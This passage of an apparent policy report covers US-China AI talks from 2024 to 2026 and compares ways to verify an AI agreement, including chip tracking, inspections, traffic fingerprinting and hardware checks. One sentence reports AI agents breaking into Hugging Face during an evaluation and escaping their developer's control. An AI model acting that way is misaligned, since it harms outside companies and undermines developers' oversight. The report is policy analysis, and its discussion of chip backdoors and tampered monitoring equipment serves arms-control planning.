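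No success in the table combined a serious grievance with intrusive inspections. India and Pakistan have a serious grievance but no inspectors, as do Japan and South Korea in their intelligence sharing. ABACC has inspectors, but the grievance between Brazil and Argentina is mild. An AI agreement between the United States and China that went beyond notices and hotlines would need intrusive inspections despite a serious grievance. The INF Treaty is the best precedent for that, followed by the early years of the Iran deal.

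Inspections made things worse in three of these six cases, but the cases cannot show how often such arrangements fail, because a different author could have picked six failures or six successes. They can help identify causes, and the order of events is fairly consistent in those three. China, Iraq and Iran all accepted inspections despite old grievances, though Iraq had little choice. The lasting damage came during or after the inspections, when the stronger side spied, left a deal that was working, or refused to apologise for a mistake.

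## The record of United States-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have never agreed to AI inspections, so they have had no inspections to disagree about. Since 2024 they have held a few meetings, issued some short statements, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They usually publish separate accounts of each meeting, and comparing the accounts is often the only way to tell what they agreed to.

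### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, American officials called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions such as the export controls on AI chips.

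China's delegation came mainly from the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America, with support from technology agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included AI specialists. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing global rules for AI, which the United States didn't endorse.

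In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time leaders of the two countries had confirmed the point in formal political language. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance.

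No second round of AI talks followed. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue and concentrated on chips.

### How the talks resumed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", though he also said he wanted some guardrails. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state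 actors.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthroughs on science and technology.

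Unofficial contacts had continued in the meantime. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has run a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Former officials and academics can keep meeting when their governments aren't speaking, but they can't make commitments on their governments' behalf.

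By 16 September Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

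AI safety had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the next meeting would be, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. A single team handling both subjects could make trade-offs easier, for example if Beijing wanted looser chip controls in return for limits on AI. But a collapse in the trade talks could also end the AI talks.

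### What the leaders agreed in Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains three sentences on AI. According to these, the two sides would establish an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

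The American version, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost the same. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side, and they differ in two places. The American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and it dates the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

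The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

The Chinese text also refers to the past, though not as a grievance. According to its fourth point, the two presidents recalled how China and the United States fought side by side in the Second World War, a shared victory that Beijing can invoke when it wants good relations. This is slight evidence that historical memory can help talks as well as hinder them, although the governments had presumably decided to cooperate before anyone chose the anecdote.

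China didn't treat the new dialogue as a replacement for global rules. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested that the incident channel reflected the narrower American approach and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

### The round due in November

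Both governments prepared for a more detailed discussion in November. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three possible directions. The two countries could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if it didn't. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that California could act first and build trust, since Washington might be slow.

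Bessent gave a less ambitious account in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described a dialogue in which the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that this involved no commitment to slow AI development. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reported that he also said Americans should have "no illusions about the differences" between the countries.

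On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had held conversations "at a technical level" and heard each other's perspectives, but that there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next exchange.

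Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the round took place. It may have been delayed, or officials may have met quietly. Washington could also say that the technical conversations Rubio described were the exchange, because the US text required one only "by" November. So outsiders can't tell whether the two governments kept a promise to meet, though a meeting is much easier to observe than compliance with a limit on training runs.

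### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

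The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or a joint agreement on AI. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

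These versions are compatible, but Xi was speaking about all AI and what the two countries ought to do, while Bessent described a specific agreement about war. Bessent also gave two accounts of the agreement's scope, first "any" military decisions and then major military operations. Under the second, a drone could choose and attack a single target without human involvement.

As far as is known, Beijing didn't publicly deny Bessent's claim. Perhaps the presidents did agree and China preferred not to publish a bilateral limit on its armed forces, or perhaps Bessent treated a general remark as a commitment. The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower but much firmer. China could easily abandon a promise that only the United States has announced, since the Chinese public hasn't heard its leader make it.

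### New chip rules in the same week

On 16 November, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which had been a way round the earlier controls. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin reported that Washington had also put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, on its export blacklist.

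The chip rules didn't stop the summit. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the rules would test the détente. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

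To a Chinese official, an American offer of talks made alongside new chip controls is weak evidence of good intentions, because a government that only wanted to keep its lead would also have reasons to talk. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported one such reason, the view of former American officials that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

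Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official sees a 30 percent chance that Washington sincerely wants mutual restraint. If a sincere government would propose talks 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent, a proposal raises the official's estimate only to about 33 percent. Easing chip controls would be a much stronger signal. If a sincere government would ease them 30 percent of the time and an insincere one 5 percent, doing so would raise the estimate from 30 to 72 percent.

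On the same assumptions, refusing to ease the controls lowers the official's estimate only from 30 to 24 percent. Even a sincere American government might keep the controls, since China's military could use the chips and Washington has no other way of slowing it. Chinese officials would therefore be wrong to treat chip controls as proof that the safety talks are a trick, although keeping the controls does deprive Washington of its most convincing gesture of sincerity.

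### What each side complains about

The Chinese complaint about chips has changed little since Geneva. A week before the Shenzhen summit, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China, which it said (in translation) exposed "the contradiction between its words and deeds". It also urged the United States not to politicise technology or pursue confrontation between blocs, but it supported the dialogue and called for cooperation to take priority over competition.

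Chinese writers also object that the United States withdraws from agreements. The Iran nuclear deal concerns China most directly, because China was a party to it when Trump withdrew in 2018. The American exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties are weaker examples, since Washington accused Russia of violating both. Chinese writers also accuse the United States of seeking talks when its lead is small. Even if this is true, it need not be a sign of bad faith, since rivals have more to lose from a race and more to gain from a mutual limit when they are close. American officials would also dispute that the lead is small, since Trump said after the Beijing summit that his country was leading "by a lot".

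In Geneva, American officials raised the misuse of AI. The accusation in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories copied American models is likely to remind them of an earlier dispute over hacking. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi each promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets, and by late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was publicly accusing China of breaking that promise. China denies such theft. The 2015 promise did not provide for inspections, so the two countries had no agreed way to settle whether China had broken it. An AI agreement without verification would leave them in the same position.

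American writers also cite China's record on arms control. China has never accepted limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and in 2020 it declined to join talks between the United States and Russia. It argues that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. This is reasonable, but the same argument would be an obstacle to an AI agreement if Beijing applied it to AI, where China is also behind. However, China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted its inspections a few years after the search of the Yinhe.

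| Complaint | Made by | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restricts chips while calling for cooperation | China | Recent conduct |
| Washington leaves agreements | China | Recent conduct |
| Washington seeks talks when its lead is small | China | Present rivalry, with past examples |
| AI safety is a pretext for keeping the American lead | China | Present rivalry |
| Chinese laboratories copy American models | United States | Recent conduct |
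| China misuses AI, and attackers use its models | United States | Recent conduct |
| China avoids or suspends arms control talks | United States | Recent conduct |
| China will always act in its own interest | United States | Present rivalry |

In the last complaint in the table, Rubio said that the Chinese system is "always going to act in the best interest of the Chinese system", and that the United States would do the same. He was describing a conflict of interest, which reassurance can't remove.

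None of the eight complaints is mainly about older history. The Chinese accounts of the Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen meetings don't mention the century of humiliation or the Yinhe. Governments write these accounts to keep relations calm, so the omission doesn't prove that memory is unimportant. But if historical grievance were a major obstacle to the talks themselves, it would probably have come up in two and a half years of public disagreement.

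Recent conduct may also become a historical grievance. The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. If they remain for another decade, many Chinese engineers and officials will have spent most of their careers under them. By then, Chinese people might see the controls as a wrong the United States never corrected, whatever the two governments had agreed about AI in the meantime.

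### What the commitments allow anyone to check

Each of the commitments so far is a promise or a plan, and neither government has published verification terms for any of them.

| Commitment | Announced by | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both | Almost nothing |
| AI dialogue, next exchange in or by November 2026 | Both | Whether the governments announce a meeting |
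| Channel for AI incidents (2026) | Both | Whether it exists, but not whether each side reports every incident |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (2026) | The United States only | Almost nothing |

The incident channel has the most practical content, but EconoTimes pointed out that public statements don't establish who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. The governments also haven't published a definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by the independent evaluator METR (2026). It isn't clear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a case like this, in which AI agents escaped their developer's control but attacked an American company.

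Yuyuan Tantian's suggested consequences for failing to report would strengthen the channel, but only for incidents that the other side discovered independently. The channel also operates only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argues in his Caixin opinion article that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Rules on testing before release would give the two governments something to verify, which would probably make the rules harder to agree on.

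The two governments resumed talks without settling any of their complaints, most likely because of advances in AI. When Bessent explained in May why they would discuss guardrails, he cited a sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. Both governments also have reason to fear that criminals or terrorists could obtain such models. Rivals with fairly bitter disputes can still talk when they share a danger.

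The talks can't show whether historical grievance would block a verifiable agreement, because they haven't yet reached the steps at which distrust should matter most. Neither government has had to admit a foreign inspector, show its data centres or accept a limit on its own companies.

The arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029. None of the AI commitments is a treaty, so the next president could easily drop them. An earlier test is the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

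## How proposed AI verification methods would work between distrustful states

Researchers have worked out in some detail what the United States and China would have to accept if they let each other check their AI data centres. Their proposals use six main methods to find AI chips and check what the chips are doing. This section calls the country under inspection the host. In an equal agreement, each country would be both host and inspecting state.

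| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Where chips are and who owns them | Location and size of data centres | Visits now, remote checks later |
| Inspecting data centres | What equipment is present and running | Layout, security, other work in the building | Now |
| Monitoring traffic | Whether data going in and out fit the declared work | Very little, if the design works | After a prototype and testing |
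| Re-running declared work | Whether the host described its work truthfully | Models and training data, if the facility leaks | After both sides build a shared facility |
| Checks built into chips | What each chip calculated | Very little, unless someone abuses the function | Several years |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Signs of undeclared work | Unrelated secrets | Now, with uncertain reliability |

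Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could begin with inspections while engineers develop better tools. That is probably right technically, but distrustful states would have to start by accepting some of the methods that expose the most. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as an agreement that also covers secret AI work by military and intelligence agencies, but still think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources.

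### Counting and locating chips

Each government would first declare its large data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit the sites and count the chips. New chips would be registered at the factory, and inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample until the chips were destroyed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

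Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Using public sources, it matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. If tracking new chips works, the search for existing ones has to succeed only once, but that is at the start of the agreement, when the parties are likely to trust each other least.

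A register reveals where a country's computing power is. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than the models, and point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. But since the bombing of Iran, a government might call the register a list of targets. China could also object that the main suppliers are all in Taiwan, the United States or US-allied countries. American officials would probably worry more about chips from China's own factories.

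Some location checks could work remotely. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a future AI agreement could use. That makes sense technically, but Beijing would be less likely to accept location checks as a neutral tool if Washington had first used them to enforce its chip controls against China.

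### Inspecting data centres

Before an inspection, the host state declares a building's layout and equipment. Inspectors then visit, perhaps at short notice, and host escorts stay with them throughout, as in nuclear arms control. They compare the rooms with the declared design, count the chips and may leave cameras that would show signs of tampering.

This shows which chips are present, but not what they calculate. Physical limits on the equipment can narrow the possibilities. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between sets. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently but couldn't combine efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code. As a last resort, the host could switch everything off, which is much easier to verify than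 a rule about what the chips may compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues on a much stricter standard, which adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring. They judged this standard "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

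Inspectors could learn about more than AI if the building also serves an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which is fairly easy for a new building but expensive for an existing one. Chinese leaders would have to defend foreign inspectors to citizens who learned about the century of humiliation at school. American opponents would probably call Chinese inspectors spies. Neither government could dismiss the fear of spying, since American operatives hid eavesdropping equipment in the camera system that UN inspectors used in Iraq.

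### Monitoring traffic in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's work without showing the inspecting state the data. Every cable entering or leaving the data centre would pass through a gateway that computes a hash of the data, a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. Any change to the data would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone.

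The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the host stores the data. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check whether the data fit the declared work. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record 96 percent of the time, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

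Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for parties that don't trust each other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light signal in the fibre, so both sides can check that the hashes are correct, and the host can see everything that the inspecting state receives. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Inspectors would still have to monitor the building. The gateway is meant to stop the host from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, but it doesn't directly prevent that work inside the data centre.

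The host's engineers could confirm that the gateway reveals very little, but the host country's public might be harder to convince, because a newspaper could describe it as a foreign tap on every cable. Customers might also object, because the host has to keep their questions and the model's answers for later checks. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping this data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

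### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can test the host's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the host saves intermediate versions of the model, along with the data and code. Inspectors choose random segments, and a separate set of chips repeats them from the saved starting points. If the account is accurate, each repeated segment should end very close to the next saved version.

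Inspectors also need to know whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Suppose 10,000 chips are available for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work needs 7 million. Power meters can help show whether the chips were busy or idle for the remaining 200,000 chip-hours. Such estimates are never exact, so the parties would have to agree in advance how large an unexplained gap is normal.

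The two sides would need a place to do the re-running. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard, and where neither can see the other's data. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it can rely on the results. The host controls what leaves the building, so only a short verdict, such as "pass" or "fail", gets out.

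Neither government is known to have built such a facility with a rival, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The facility would also hold more valuable secrets than any other part of the system, because model weights and training data would have to enter it. American officials already accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models. If a Chinese company released a suspiciously similar model soon after a check, American officials might blame the facility, and its operators would struggle to prove that nothing had leaked. Harack and colleagues allow the inspecting state to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests, but Chinese officials might object to this secrecy.

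Re-running could also cause false alarms, because the same AI calculation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Baker and colleagues list six causes of this variation when a trained model answers questions, including deliberate randomness and rounding errors, and think fairly simple methods could eliminate all six. The parties should do this before an agreement starts, or a rounding error could look like a false declaration.

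### Building checks into chips

A chip could also record the code and data it uses and sign the record with a secret key. It would start only with approved software. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

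In principle, checks built into chips reveal the most because they record calculations where they happen. But both sides have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough, and manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues think nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. They expect new built-in checks to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, whereas separate devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work.

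Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a security processor that would accompany each AI chip and certify how the chip is used. Adapting an existing design after an international review would probably be quickest. But reviewers can miss a subtle weakness, so Aarne and Petrie expect that sufficiently suspicious states might accept only a new design in which rivals had justified every choice to each other. They mention suspicions that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

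If rivals couldn't design a processor together, each side could make its own to the same specification, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Each side could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, although both would still need to trust the casing. Aarne and Petrie think the extra overhead would be tolerable, for example if it rose from 5 to 10 percent.

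Two governments that trusted each other's engineers could adapt existing chips, but two that distrusted each other because of past spying would have to pay for a new design, wait for it, and monitor production. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing one representative of each bloc at the factory and testing a random sample of finished devices in detail. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors who tested one device in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised device.

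### The H20 dispute

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how a government may react when it suspects hidden functions in a rival's chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export rules. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. That summer, the Trump administration lifted an effective ban on selling the H20 to China.

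On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chips and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator said that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature.

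Xinhua's English report says that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* is stronger, saying they had been "exposed for having serious security issues". Neither version names an expert or describes a specific flaw. Some press coverage was more dramatic. Tang's headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025), described Nvidia's chief executive as being brought before the regulator, but Xinhua reported only that the regulator had summoned the company.

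*Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) reported the next day that Nvidia had denied its chips had backdoors, or hidden ways to gain access. In a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against proposals to add such functions. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA promoted in the 1990s and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The example supports Nvidia's argument that backdoors are dangerous, but it also reminds Chinese readers that an American agency once wanted a backdoor.

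By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The emphasis on sensitive work suggests a real security concern, but Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it doesn't seem to have published evidence of a backdoor in them.

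More than a year later, an American congressman partly supported what the regulator had said about the technology. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

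If Foster is right, Nvidia could add tracking to its chips, but that doesn't show that it secretly put tracking in the H20. Someone who already suspected the company could easily confuse the two claims. Nvidia also had no simple way to prove that the H20 had no hidden tracking, since nobody can fully examine a finished chip without destroying it.

In its statement, the regulator justified the summons by citing recent proposals in Congress and didn't mention the century of humiliation or any other historical grievance. An AI agreement might use the same location checks that worried Beijing in 2025, but China would have helped choose them and American chips would be subject to them too. This would make a large political difference.

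### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Most of the other methods start from the host's own declarations, but intelligence agencies and insiders may reveal what those leave out. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees would see the parts of their employer's declaration that concerned their own work and could report anything false in regular, private meetings with inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when inspectors can confirm a report independently, to discourage invented accusations.

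Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But as AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people may know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could be required to train these systems to report violations.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so they could start quickly, but Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear. They would also endanger the people involved. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run might be accused of treason, and an American engineer with relatives in China might attract suspicion just by attending such meetings. Both countries would need laws protecting these conversations.

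Intelligence agencies will watch their rivals with or without an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own work. But a government often can't show its evidence without revealing how it was collected, so the accused government and third countries can't judge it. American officials were sure the Yinhe was carrying chemical weapons ingredients, but inspectors found none. Using intelligence to decide where to send inspectors would be safer than making a public accusation.

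### What an alarm means to each side

Any of these methods could raise a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspection catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest hosts. Two governments see the same result, but before the inspection one thought there was a 5 percent chance that the host was cheating, while the other thought there was a 50 percent chance.

In 1,000 similar cases, the first government expects 50 cheats and 950 honest hosts. The inspection would raise an alarm about 45 of the cheats and 47.5 of the honest hosts, so 45 of the 92.5 alarms, or 49 percent, would be correct. The second government expects 500 cheats and 500 honest hosts. It would expect 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms would be correct.

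The share of clean results that are wrong would also differ between the two governments. In the first government's 1,000 cases, the inspection would miss 5 cheats and clear 902.5 honest hosts, so about 0.6 percent of clean results would be wrong. In the second government's cases, it would miss 50 cheats and clear 475 honest hosts, so 9.5 percent would be wrong.

| Suspicion before inspection | After an alarm | After a clean result |
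|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

If two governments would each leave the agreement once they were 75 percent sure of cheating, the same alarm would make the more suspicious government leave and the other stay. Even after a clean inspection, the more suspicious government would still suspect cheating more than the other did before the inspection.

Frequent inspections make a false alarm more likely. An honest host with a 95 percent chance of passing each inspection has a 54 percent chance (0.95^12) of passing 12 in a row, and so a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes that an error in one inspection doesn't make an error in the next more likely. In practice, one faulty meter might cause the same alarm every month. Fewer honest hosts would then have a false alarm, but some would have many.

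Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would lower the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 inspections from 46 to 11 percent. Each alarm would also be more informative, raising the first government's suspicion to 83 percent instead of 49 percent. But demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm would probably also let more violations through.

A second method could check every alarm from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both methods would raise an alarm in only 0.25 percent of inspections of an honest host, and the chance of this happening at least once in 12 inspections would be about 3 percent. The two methods together would catch 81 percent of violations, compared with 90 percent for one method alone. Their errors would be independent only if the methods failed for different reasons. Traffic monitoring and staff interviews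 probably would, while two power meters from the same manufacturer might not.

A second method wouldn't always settle whether a state had cheated. If it found nothing after an alarm from the first, the less suspicious government would put the chance of cheating at 9 percent, but the more suspicious one would still put it at 65 percent. The parties would therefore need an agreed way to resolve alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and then, if necessary, a focused investigation of the site or people concerned. If doubts remained, the host could allow more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the inspecting state could ask the host to switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

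Governments with a grievance have particular reason to agree on how to handle alarms before the first one occurs. A request to shut down a data centre would look much more like an attempt at humiliation if the rival had just invented the procedure. Even under an agreed procedure, a shutdown could seriously harm an honest host, so the parties should require strong evidence for one.

### Whether verification removes the need for trust

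Scher and Thiergart write that strong verification is crucial whether the approach is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify". States that can check each other don't need to trust each other's intentions, as the START treaties showed. But both governments still have to trust the inspectors and equipment, and agree on what the results mean.

The host has to trust inspectors not to pass what they see to military planners, and the inspecting state has to trust them to report honestly. Escorts and mixed teams can help, but they couldn't have reassured Saddam Hussein much while another part of the American government was trying to overthrow him.

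Doubts about the equipment are harder to remove by inspecting more often. Suppose the second government, which began with 50 percent suspicion, thinks there is a one in five chance that a cheating host has compromised the equipment so that it never raises an alarm. With fully trusted equipment, two clean results would lower its suspicion to about 1 percent. With this doubt, they lower it only to 19 percent, and further clean results don't lower it any more because they all come from the same equipment. Examining the equipment would help much more than another inspection. Cankaya and colleagues' splitters let both sides check the same signal, so they are more useful between rivals than a sealed device that one side supplies.

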